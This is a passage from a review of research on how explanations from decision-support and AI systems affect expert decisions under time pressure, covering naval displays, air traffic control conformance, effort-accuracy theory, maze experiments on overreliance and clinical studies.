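In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) tested a prototype with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team handled four simulated peacekeeping missions crowded with ambiguous contacts, for a total of 32 runs. The teams had the prototype beside their normal displays in two missions and only the normal displays in the other two.

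Teams using the prototype picked out significantly more of the contacts that five independent experts considered critical, both early and midway through the missions. Late in the missions there was no real difference, possibly because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they exchanged less sensor information by voice.

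Teams issued about as many warnings with the prototype as without it, and they spent about the same share of their conversation on critical contacts. Some of the experts doubted that more warnings would have been a good sign on a peacekeeping mission. Observers who checked once a minute found officers attending to the prototype 66 percent of the time, and the officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

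This is good evidence that experts under time pressure can benefit from seeing information more clearly, but weaker evidence that the displays helped because they matched the way experts think. The researchers tested all the displays together, so they could not measure what each contributed. In earlier tests, officers using the normal displays had confused contact 7003 with contact 7033 and forgotten whether aircraft were climbing or descending. A screen that kept these details visible would help almost anyone, whatever strategy they used.

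The display comparing data to normal values was the most literal attempt to support feature matching, since it did the matching and showed the result as coloured squares. Officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version. Officers did like being able to move the cursor over a square and read the underlying data. Their reaction to one display is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that experts would rather see the cues and do the matching themselves.

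### Expertise, risk and time

Simkute and colleagues published a more general design guide in 2021, the Expertise, Risk and Time (ERT) framework. It sorts decisions into eight segments by whether the person is an expert or a novice, whether a mistake would have serious consequences, and whether time is short. It includes design goals for each segment.

For experts making high-risk decisions, six goals apply whether or not time is short, and time pressure adds three more:

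| Design goal | Example on the screen | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convey the risk | Alerts, colours, words such as "critical" | Always |
| Help experts recognise patterns and imagine outcomes | Explanations set in the context of the job; checklists | Always |
| Show the noise in the data | Tools for exploring variants within a category | Always |
| Encourage analysis | Controls that change an input and show the effect on the output | Always |
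| Slow the decision down | An extra step to open or acknowledge the explanation | Always |
| Allow flexible searching | Details of any data point on request | Always |
| Support serial processing | One piece of information at a time | When time is short |
| Make critical information stand out | Highlighted features with their weights | When time is short |
| Reduce clutter | Details hidden until the cursor passes over them | When time is short |

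Simkute would give experts with plenty of time a screen they can explore, and experts in a hurry a sparser one that highlights the key cues. Simkute argues that people under time pressure tend to consult every source they are offered, even when they can't absorb them all, and that extra information can make them overconfident. This limits the case for showing raw data, since an expert with only a minute may need to see the noise in one important reading but not in twenty.

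Under the framework, designers should help experts who make high-risk decisions under time pressure to process information quickly, one item at a time, but should also put an obstacle in their way so that they think harder. These two aims are in tension, and Simkute does not explain how to achieve both. One of the thesis's examples illustrates the problem.

In an imagined example, a journalist named Ada has a few minutes to choose a photograph of three political leaders for a breaking story that millions of people will read. A designer consults the framework, whose goals include supporting serial processing and slowing the decision down. The screen she designs shows one item at a time, hides the details, highlights critical information and warns Ada of the risk, but it contains nothing to slow her decision down.

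A designer could reconcile the two goals by adding a delay only where waiting does little harm. The framework makes this difficult because it defines time pressure as either the harm caused by delay or the time available. An extra click is harmless under a deadline with time to spare, but not when each moment of delay makes the result worse.

The framework also identifies experts by how familiar they say they are with a task or how much experience they have. Neither shows that a person meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, so an experienced stockbroker would get the screen designed for experts even without meeting those conditions.

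The ERT framework rests on a literature review. Simkute later added invented scenarios, written with a journalist's help, and workshops in which interface designers suggested features. The scenarios and workshops can show that designers find the framework usable. Testing whether it improves decisions would require comparing the decisions of experts who use the recommended screens with those of experts who use other screens.

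### Advice that copies the expert

Researchers in air traffic control have tested a related idea, that experts will accept a machine's advice more readily if it solves problems their way. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn call this match strategic conformance, defined as how closely the automation's problem-solving style, including both the solution and the reasoning behind it, matches the individual's. The experiments mainly varied the solution.

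In the first study, Hilburn, Westin and Borst recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. They then disguised the traffic and presented each controller's own solutions as the computer's advice. According to the summary by Westin, Borst and colleagues in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, controllers accepted this advice more often than advice that didn't match their style, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

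Yet controllers also rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, nearly a quarter, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. The follow-up by Westin and colleagues looked for the reason. Controllers may not always solve the same conflict in the same way, they may distrust advice from a machine, or the display may not have made the advice clear enough.

Fourteen controllers, nine of them trainees, each solved one conflict four times, with other traffic in between so that they wouldn't recognise it. Ten were consistent all four times under at least one of the researchers' four definitions of consistency. The choice of definition mattered a lot. For example, turning aircraft A to pass behind aircraft B leaves the two in the same relation as turning B to pass in front of A, but a controller may consider these quite different solutions. The first experiment may therefore have sometimes copied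 the wrong feature of a controller's style.

The trainees later received advice on the same conflict. They accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice that matched and 12 of 18 that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half the time they had a richer display, which showed the safe headings at every speed instead of only the current one. They said it made the reasoning behind a solution easier to understand, but it didn't significantly affect whether they accepted the advice. Westin and colleagues point out that even the richer display did not necessarily explain why the system had chosen one solution over another.

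The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, whether or not it matched their style and whether the researchers attributed it to a machine or a human controller. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. With so few people and almost no rejections, the experiment could not show whether matching made any difference to them.

A larger study by Westin and colleagues varied both conformance and transparency, with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The advice matched the individual controller's preferences, matched the group's, or came from a model that looked for the best solution regardless of preferences. At the lowest level of transparency, controllers saw only a line showing the new heading. The next level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest added a written explanation, including how far apart the advice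 was meant to keep the aircraft.

Conformance affected how controllers responded to the advice, including whether they accepted it and how much they agreed with it. They responded better to the optimised advice when it aimed for a separation close to the one they preferred. Advice may therefore not need to match an expert's whole solution if it matches the expert's preference on something important. The main effects reported in the study's abstract all concern conformance, not transparency.

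Personalised advice was also hard to produce. The 36 conflicts each controller had solved in advance were too little data for a machine-learning model of that controller, so the researchers had to look for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and build the advice from those.

### When the first impression is wrong

An explanation that matches the pattern an expert already sees may reinforce a mistaken judgment. In the Navy's tests of its older displays, officers sometimes formed an early view of a contact and kept it for the rest of the mission, regardless of new information. The Israeli general who decided that the Libyan airliner was hostile was also fitting the evidence to a pattern, and a screen showing how closely the flight resembled an attack would probably have made him more certain.

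The danger is greatest when a system copies the expert's way of solving problems. Suppose a controller chooses correctly between two options in 80 cases out of 100, and a system is equally accurate but makes errors unrelated to hers. Both will be right in 64 cases and both wrong in four, so when they agree they will be right 94 percent of the time. They will disagree in the other 32 cases, which include 16 of her 20 mistakes. A perfect copy of the controller would agree with her every time, so its agreement would be no evidence that she was right, and it would catch none of her mistakes.

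The conformance experiments provide little evidence about this danger. In the study with 14 controllers, the researchers told participants that the advice would always resolve the conflict, so the study could not measure how often controllers accepted wrong advice.

Westin and colleagues accept that a conforming system will sometimes reproduce human errors. They suggest that a new system should closely match its users' solutions at first and then, as users come to trust it, offer better solutions that differ from theirs. This could help with adoption, but controllers who have learned to accept advice because it resembles their own thinking may keep accepting it when it no longer does, without having learned to check it.

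A better reply is that explanations should also show the cues that don't fit. According to data/frame theory, people should test a frame as well as commit to it, and the Navy's basis for assessment listed the evidence against the system's conclusion for this reason. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study of Army intelligence analysts in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced the tendency to favour confirming evidence. Kaur and colleagues suggest showing a doctor past cases that look similar but had a different diagnosis. For the trauma physician, the most useful of the three similar patients on the screen might be the one who did not need a massive transfusion.

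It is hard to get a hurried expert to look at an explanation. Officers in the evaluation by Morrison and colleagues said the basis for assessment helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time. But it was in the bottom half of the screen, and they mostly used the displays in the top half, which were designed for quick decisions. Contrary evidence probably has to be as quick to read as the pattern it contradicts. On the Vincennes, a line sloping upwards would have contradicted all five reports that the airliner was descending, without anyone having to read a list.

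## The case that explanations work by making checking cheaper

The time and effort involved put busy naval officers off reading the list of evidence. On another view of explanations, people check a recommendation when doing so seems worth the effort, and an explanation helps if it makes checking quick and easy enough. This view comes from economics and the psychology of choice, and goes back to Herbert Simon's argument for satisficing.

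### Simon's argument for stopping early

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people choose the best of all their options. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, pointed out that this would require a person to put a value on every possible outcome, rank them all consistently and, unless the outcomes were certain, give each one a probability. He saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He proposed that they often satisfice instead, settling for an option that is good enough.

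One of Simon's examples is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. A rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon argued that the seller may never have both offers at once. Offers can arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Looking for a good option instead of the best one also saves a great deal of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could go about 10<sup>24</sup> different ways. In two positions he tried, finding a good move required examining fewer than 100 variations.

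The seller could try to calculate exactly how long to hold out. Simon derived the formula for the best acceptance price, but noted that using it requires almost complete knowledge of the offers still to come. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) objected for the same reason to economists' assumption that people search until the cost of looking further equals the gain. People would have to estimate those costs and gains in a situation already too complicated for them. Simon thought they instead settle for an option that is good enough, by a standard that rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

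### Counting the effort of a decision

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson also thought that thinking takes effort, and they tried to measure how much. In their effort-accuracy theory, people know several decision strategies and choose among them by weighing each one's likely accuracy against the effort it takes. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) breaks strategies down into elementary operations, such as reading a value, multiplying it by a weight, adding two numbers or comparing them. It measures a strategy's effort by counting the operations it needs, giving more weight to the harder ones.

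To test this, they trained seven adults to use six strategies for choosing among job candidates. Each person made 20 choices with each strategy. The candidates' scores were hidden in boxes on a screen, and a box opened only if the person moved the mouse to it in the order the strategy required. The researchers therefore knew roughly which operations each choice involved.

A model based on these operations accounted for 84 percent of the variation in decision times, compared with 75 percent for a model that counted only how many values people read. Reading a value took about 1.2 seconds, including the mouse movement. An addition took 0.8 seconds and a multiplication 2.2. Comparisons seemed to take less than a tenth of a second, although the researchers could not separate them well from eliminating an option.

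### Three vehicles and three attributes

Suppose an operator controls three uninhabited vehicles and has to send one to inspect an unknown boat. Each vehicle has a score out of ten for how soon it could arrive, how much fuel it has and how good its camera is. These figures are invented:

| Vehicle | Arrival (weight 5) | Fuel (weight 3) | Camera (weight 2) | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
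| A | 7 | 6 | 6 | 65 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 9 | 70 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 8 | 73 |

To find the best vehicle without help, the operator reads nine scores, multiplies each by its weight, does six additions to get three totals and makes two comparisons to find the highest. That is 26 operations if she knows the weights by heart. Bettman and colleagues had people look up the weight for every score, which would bring the number to 35.

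Satisficing takes far fewer operations. Suppose the operator will accept any vehicle that scores at least 5 on everything, and she happens to look at A first. She reads its three scores, compares each with the minimum, and sends A after six operations.

Counting every operation equally understates the difference, because multiplication is slow. At the speeds Bettman and colleagues measured, the 26 operations would take about 36 seconds and the six about four.

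If the operator has only 25 seconds, she can respond in three ways:

- **Work faster.** She does all 26 operations, but nearly half as fast again as usual, and probably makes more slips.
- **Use less information.** She ignores the camera, the least important attribute. This leaves 17 operations, which take about 23 seconds.
- **Change strategy.** She satisfices, or she simply picks the vehicle that would arrive soonest, which takes three reads and two comparisons.

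In this case, ignoring the camera still leads her to C. Picking the earliest arrival gives her B, which is low on fuel, and satisficing gives her A. Bettman and colleagues report that, in computer simulations, simple strategies could be nearly as accurate as full weighting with far less effort, but none did well in every situation. In related experiments, people adapted their strategies to the options and to time pressure.

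### How a display changes the cheapest strategy

Now suppose a system recommends vehicle C. What the operator can check, and how cheaply, depends on what else the screen shows:

| What she looks at | Operations | What she can establish | What she takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the recommendation | 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| C's three scores | 6 | C meets her minimum standards | The scores, and that no other vehicle is much better |
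| Totals for all three vehicles | 5 | C has the highest total | The scores, the weights and the arithmetic |
| All nine scores | 26 | C is best by her own weights | The scores |

With C's scores on the screen, satisficing takes less effort than any other way of checking. It may also take less effort than satisficing without advice. An unaided operator who happened to start with B would need four operations to find that it was short of fuel and another six for A. The recommendation gives an operator a workable vehicle to start with, as recognition does for an expert.

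When the display shows totals for all three vehicles, finding the best option takes five operations and finding one that is good enough takes six. At the measured speeds the two take almost exactly the same time, so an operator who cares at all about accuracy should switch from satisficing to comparing the totals, which looks like optimising.

However, she is now optimising according to the system's weights. Suppose the boat is moving fast, so arrival should have a weight of 8 and the other attributes 1 each. B would then score 77, A 68 and C, the recommended vehicle, only 65. C would drop from first to last, and the operator couldn't tell that from the totals on the screen. She could work it out from the nine scores, but the totals have given her a reason not to read them.

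### What a check is worth

Accepting the recommendation without any check is always the cheapest strategy, so if effort were all that mattered, nobody would check anything. The theory also has to say what a check is worth:

Value of a check = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × cost of the error

If the advice is wrong 10 percent of the time, an error does 100 units of harm, and checking catches 80 percent of errors, a check prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units of harm. If haste reduces the share of errors caught to 40 percent, a check prevents only 4 units. A check that takes effort equivalent to 6 units of harm is therefore worth making in the first case but not in the second. It has to catch more than 60 percent of errors to be worthwhile.

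An explanation could make the hurried check worthwhile either by halving its cost to 3 or by making errors easier to see, so that the operator catches 70 percent of them even in a hurry and the check is worth 7. An explanation that takes a long time to read can instead raise the cost. This matters most when every second of delay does harm, because time pressure then makes a check more costly as well as less reliable. Experiments that give people explanations under a deadline test only the loss of reliability, unless they also charge people for the time they use.

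The calculation also shows why people can reasonably check a reliable system less. If the advice is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the same careful check is worth 1.6, well below the 6 needed to justify it.

The formula slightly overstates the value of checking because it assumes that an operator who notices an error can correct it with no further loss, and that a check never leads her to reject correct advice. If the careful check also made her wrongly override 3 percent of the correct recommendations, at a loss of 100 each, its value would fall from 8 to 5.3 and it would no longer be worth making.

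### Aids that made a strategy easier

The theory predicts that people will change strategy when a computer makes another one easier. Todd tested this with three experiments in *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*. People thought aloud while choosing among as many as 20 options. In the second experiment, those without an aid checked options against minimum standards, much as Simon described. Almost all those with the aid used elimination by aspects, which means discarding every option that fails on the most important attribute, then every remaining option that fails on the next, and so on.

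People might have chosen elimination because they preferred it, or because the aid made nothing else easy enough. In the third experiment, Todd made the aid give less help with elimination and more with an additive strategy, which weighs the differences between options across all the attributes. People tended to move toward the strategy that had become easier, and there was some evidence that they would use the additive strategy if the aid made it easy enough.

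Todd later ran a series of experiments with Izak Benbasat, published between 1991 and 2000. Taylor's *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence on Perceptions of Effort and Accuracy* summarises their main conclusion that if an aid makes a more accurate strategy at least as easy as a simpler one, people should use the more accurate strategy and decide better. The totals for the three vehicles meet this condition.

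In Todd and Benbasat's account, accuracy seems to matter to people mainly when two strategies take about the same effort. Taylor writes that Chu and Spires disagreed in 2000, arguing that people trade quality against effort all the time and reporting that a model built on this idea fitted Todd and Benbasat's 1994 data better. Under their model, an aid could lead someone to work harder than before if the extra work improved accuracy enough.

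Taylor also questions how Todd and Benbasat measured accuracy. They asked people to choose, for example, an apartment as if for themselves, then judged each choice by how close it came to the option with the best weighted total. But someone who rejects every apartment above a certain rent may be choosing just as they want to. In a 1975 study that Taylor cites, people thought that checking options against minimum standards was more likely to find the best one than the other strategies they tried. Some of Todd and Benbasat's participants may therefore have been trying to be accurate when they seemed to be saving effort.

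The experiments still support the claim that people change how they decide when an aid changes the relative effort of different strategies. But these aids helped with the steps of choosing, and participants did not have to judge whether a machine's recommendation was right. The best evidence on that judgment comes from a set of maze experiments.

### Five experiments with mazes

By 2022 several studies had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Some researchers blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that checking the explanations in these studies took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if checking the machine's answer to a question about a passage means reading an argument as demanding as the passage itself, the explanation saves no work.

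The researchers recruited people online and showed them mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to people's accuracy when working alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. They measured how often people accepted the wrong suggestions.

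The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, as the theory predicts when checking is harder. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and made them more accurate overall.

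The second study varied how hard the explanation was to use. Some people got the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. In both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted line. In a further analysis, the written directions were no better than no explanation, although they contained the same path as the highlighted line. This is the most useful of the five results for designers because it separates what an explanation contains from how hard it is to use.

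The third study made errors as obvious as possible. For 16 people, the line stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice they can see is wrong, but a real system could not offer the same help, because if it could detect that its path went through a wall, it would not have suggested that exit.

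In the fourth study, 114 people earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. In the formula, a higher cost of error makes a check worth more.

In the last study, 76 people chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until they could tell how many credits each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

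Together, the studies make a good case that people check more when checking takes less effort or errors have greater consequences. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted path would reduce misuse in medium mazes, and they did not find that it did. They suggest that these mazes may not have been hard enough. That may be right, but without an independent measure of effort, proponents of the theory can explain away almost any negative result by saying that the explanation did not save enough work. Counting operations, as Bettman and colleagues did, would help prevent this by setting out in advance how much effort each explanation saves.

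### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the system reached that answer. Mazes are an unusually good task for explanations because a person can easily see whether a suggested path goes through a wall or reaches the exit.

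The standard in this argument is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The paper tabulates 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five of them, involving mazes and various kinds of question answering, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people did as well with only the recommendation and a confidence figure.

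The table is less decisive than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and someone who already knows that an explanation helped may be more inclined to judge that it allowed verification. The five successes also involved different tasks from most of the failures, as well as different explanations. For example, a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend is hard to verify whatever explanation is given.

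Still, the argument explains why the same form of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. If a system gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that states this, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the phrases of praise, the reader learns little, because the rest of the review may be scathing.

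When people can verify answers, even a poor system can be useful. Fok gives the example of a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 percent of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone would accept the correct tenth of its answers and do the rest unaided, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent. A person in a hurry might not want this help, though, because they would have to check ten answers, on average, to find each correct one.

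Many explanations allow only a one-sided check. If a system's suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may lead to the same exit. Similarly, if feature weights show that a system diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. A sensible-looking explanation proves much less, because a system can be wrong for a plausible reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then a doctor who rejects the explanation may throw out a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't, she still has to work out the answer herself, so the explanation has saved her no time.

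Checking that an option is the best one is harder still. Fok and Weld imagine a person trying to find the closest of three exits from a maze. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but showing only the path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two paths. The operator with three vehicles has the same problem when the screen shows only C's scores.

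The trauma physician's screen does poorly on this test. "Systolic pressure 86: +4" lets her confirm on the monitor that the pressure is 86. Checking inputs like this could catch a wrong reading or another patient's haemoglobin result, but the patient may still not need blood even if every input is correct. She can easily check the projected pressure too, but only after the ten minutes it covers have passed.

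Some uncertainty will remain whatever the screen shows. Fok points out that two people with identical loan applications may receive the same advice, and one may repay while the other defaults. If relying on advice is appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right, the lender was right to rely on it in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the two beforehand. Fok prefers to ask whether the system was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know. By this standard, a physician can accept advice that turns out to be wrong without having made a mistake, so counting misuse by outcomes will sometimes treat bad luck as a mistake.

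### Who decides whether to check?

A central problem for the theory is that, to decide whether a check is worthwhile, the operator would need to know how often the advice is wrong, how likely she is to catch an error and how serious the error would be. Working that out may take longer than the check. Simon made the same objection about the house seller, and it also applies to people who are supposed to be weighing effort against accuracy. Bettman and colleagues could not address it in their experiment because they told people which strategy to use, which they acknowledge removed the work of choosing one.

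Defenders of the theory can reply that people learn which strategy to use instead of working out the best one each time. If an operator has skipped the check on many routine tasks without trouble, but regretted skipping it on a few unusual ones, they may start to check the unusual ones automatically. Simon similarly thought that standards which adjust with experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as a full calculation that included the time and effort of searching.

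This reply works well when people find out how their choices turned out. Participants in the main maze studies practised first with immediate feedback, and the practice rounds included wrong suggestions. Many experts get less feedback. If a system is wrong once in 100 times and an operator sees two recommendations a shift, she will see an error about once every 50 shifts, and she may never hear about the errors she accepts. The air-ambulance physicians who did not learn what happened to their patients would have trouble learning when to check. People may then settle into a habit of checking, or of not checking, that has little to do with how useful checking is.

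People can also stop reading an explanation as soon as it looks plausible, as some users of interpretability tools do. They would then spend some of the time and effort that a check takes but get little of its benefit.

### Can the theory describe experts?

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special skill at the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes partly because solving them requires no expertise, and they say that practitioners in fields such as medicine may weigh the effort of checking against its benefits quite differently. The stakes were also only a few cents per maze, far lower than when a patient's life is at risk.

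The theory could account for experts by assuming that they gain more from checking and do it with less effort, since an expert may catch more errors in less time. If she has already reached her own answer, as many clinicians had in the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, comparing it with the recommendation takes almost no effort, so she would have little reason to read an explanation unless the two differed. Neither the maze studies nor the experiments on decision aids tested this prediction.

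Recognition is harder to fit into the theory. Bettman and colleagues could count reads and multiplications because their participants followed a fixed procedure. A fire commander who sees smoke coming from under a roof and knows at once that the fire has spread might have performed one operation or fifty. Researchers who count recognition as many operations have to guess the number. If they count it as one, it will take the least effort of any strategy in nearly every case, and the theory will predict that experts always use it.

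Researchers could measure how long recognition takes and use that time to estimate the effort involved. They could then compare recognition with other strategies, but they would be measuring effort and no longer predicting it. Time is also an imperfect guide to effort. In the job-candidate experiment, how long a choice took had a correlation of only 0.29 with how hard people said it was.

Even if designers could measure effort well, they would still need to know what an expert has to check. The commander at the highway sign, for example, overlooked the size of the ladder belt. If a note had stated the smallest person the belt could hold, he could have read it and made one comparison. To put that note on a screen, a designer would have to know that a commander was likely to overlook size.

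## The case that explanations mainly win agreement

Even an easy check catches no errors if people skip it. On a more pessimistic view of explanations, hurried readers often treat the presence of one as a reason to accept the recommendation. If they are satisficing (settling for a good-enough answer), the explanation can give them the reassurance they need to stop searching without helping them judge whether the recommendation is right.

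The trauma physician might read "Systolic pressure 86: +4", see a pressure she knows is dangerous, and order the blood. The line would look the same if a spinal injury, rather than blood loss, had lowered the man's pressure. If this view is correct, explanations should speed up agreement, reduce disuse, and increase misuse.

### Faster agreement

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), Wysocki, Davies and colleagues asked 23 professionals whether to admit to hospital or send home each of ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A tool scored the likely severity of each patient's illness from 0 to 3 and recommended admission for scores above 1.

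For the first five patients, the professionals saw only the score and the recommendation. For the other five they also saw an explanation. One chart placed the patient among earlier patients, and another showed how far each feature had pushed the score towards admission or discharge.

| Median time per patient | Score only | Score and explanation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When they agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds | 0.04 |
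| When they disagreed | 61 seconds | 84 seconds | 0.17 |

Only the ten-second difference in time to agree was statistically significant, and not by much. The 23-second difference in time to disagree was larger, but it came from fewer decisions and could easily be due to chance. The total time people spent on the two sets of patients did not differ significantly.

The two sets also contained different patients, and everyone saw the set with explanations last. Wysocki and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have sped up because they had got used to the format or lost interest. Nine of the 23 spent less than six minutes in total on the ten patients.

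Even if explanations did save ten seconds, the saving could have more than one cause. A professional who had already decided to admit a patient might glance at the chart, find the features she expected and move on. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias in this. But she would also agree faster if the explanation had made the recommendation quicker to check.

Wrong advice is a better test of whether explanations mainly win agreement. Each set included one patient whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home, because it accounted only for COVID-19 and not for complications of cancer treatment. Of the 23 professionals, 15 followed the wrong recommendation when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. This is the opposite of what the pessimistic view predicts, but each condition had only one such patient, and the one shown with an explanation may have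 been easier to get right.

### Settling for a plausible answer

People may stop early even when they have plenty of time and know how such explanations work. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had the data, the model and ordinary programming tools, while four others had interpretability tools, which chart how each feature affects a model's predictions.

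The group without interpretability tools took 19.7 minutes on average and answered 59 percent of the questions correctly. The groups with tools took 3.3 to 4.6 minutes and answered 41 to 44 percent correctly, yet they were more confident in their answers. Two of the four tools were interactive, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder. People found that the interactive tools took more effort to use than the static charts, but did no better with them.

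Part of the difference in time is an artefact, because people without the tools had to find or write code to see how the model worked. The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. Kaur and colleagues attribute it to satisficing, meaning that people took the first answer that looked plausible on a chart.

The way Kaur and colleagues scored the answers makes this hard to establish. Each question had five options, of which two were correct and three were plausible, including one of the correct ones. Someone choosing at random would therefore get 40 percent right and pick a plausible option 60 percent of the time. People with interpretability tools gave 470 answers, and 60 percent of these were plausible, so people who settled for a plausible answer and people who hardly tried would look much the same in the totals. Kaur and colleagues report that the plausible but wrong answers were mainly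 the ones that looked most obvious on the charts, which suggests that people had at least glanced at the charts.

None of these practitioners had to accept or reject a recommendation, and the researchers deliberately left out urgent decisions. The experiment makes it plausible that a clear chart can lead people to stop searching too soon, but it did not test whether such a chart would lead a hurried physician to accept wrong advice.

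### Boxes and comparison images

A 2024 experiment on chest X-rays came closer to the physician's situation. In it, 220 US physicians, most still in training, each diagnosed eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Six of the recommendations were right and two were wrong.

Some physicians, chosen at random, saw a local explanation, which covers the particular case. It was a box around the part of the X-ray that had led to the system's diagnosis. The rest saw a global explanation, which describes how the system works in general. They learned that the system compared X-rays with typical examples, and they saw the typical example for the diagnosis it had recommended.

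| | Box on the X-ray | Typical image for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians were significantly more accurate with boxes when the advice was right, and they spent about four seconds less on it. The small difference with wrong advice could be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect because each physician saw only two wrong recommendations.

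The researchers calculated "simple trust", a measure based on how quickly physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice. It was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers warn that boxes may encourage physicians to rely on the advice without checking it. But the measure divides agreement by time, so an explanation that is quicker to take in scores higher even if people agree no more often.

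The results for individual X-rays suggest that the boxes did more than persuade physicians to accept the advice. When the advice was right, accuracy for a rib fracture was 64 percent with the box, compared with 46 percent with the comparison image. For a hiatus hernia, it was 97 percent with the box and 80 percent with the comparison image. The differences were much smaller for the other six X-rays. A physician who reads "rib fracture" still has to find the fracture among 24 ribs, and a box shows her where to look.

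Every physician in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind made them more likely to accept advice than the recommendation alone would have.

### When quick agreement pays

Defenders of explanations can accept that people agree quickly but argue that this is not a fault, because when advice is usually right, most of the time spent doubting it is wasted. They would judge an explanation by whether it raises acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice.

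For a choice between two options, such as giving blood or not, the effect on accuracy is:

Change in correct decisions = share of advice that is right × rise in acceptance of right advice − share that is wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong advice

Suppose the advice is right 80 percent of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 10 percentage points. In 100 decisions, people make 0.8 × 10 = 8 more correct ones by accepting right advice and 0.2 × 10 = 2 fewer by accepting wrong advice. They make six more correct decisions overall, even though the explanation did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

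Explanations that only persuade people to agree can still be useful, because agreeing more often with a good system can improve accuracy. Better accuracy therefore doesn't refute the view that explanations mainly win agreement. When an experiment reports only accuracy, readers can't tell whether an explanation informed people or merely made them more compliant with a good system.

The gain depends on how much right advice people were rejecting. If an expert already accepts 97 percent of it, an explanation can raise that by at most 3 points, which adds 2.4 correct decisions in 100. A 15-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice would add three wrong ones. The gain can also disappear when accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. In the first example, if it did five times as much harm, the two extra mistakes would outweigh the eight avoided.

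### Wrong advice with reasons attached

Explanations ought to be most useful when a model is wrong for a visible reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Some clinicians saw only a model's predictions, while others also saw image-based explanations. Some of the models were systematically biased.

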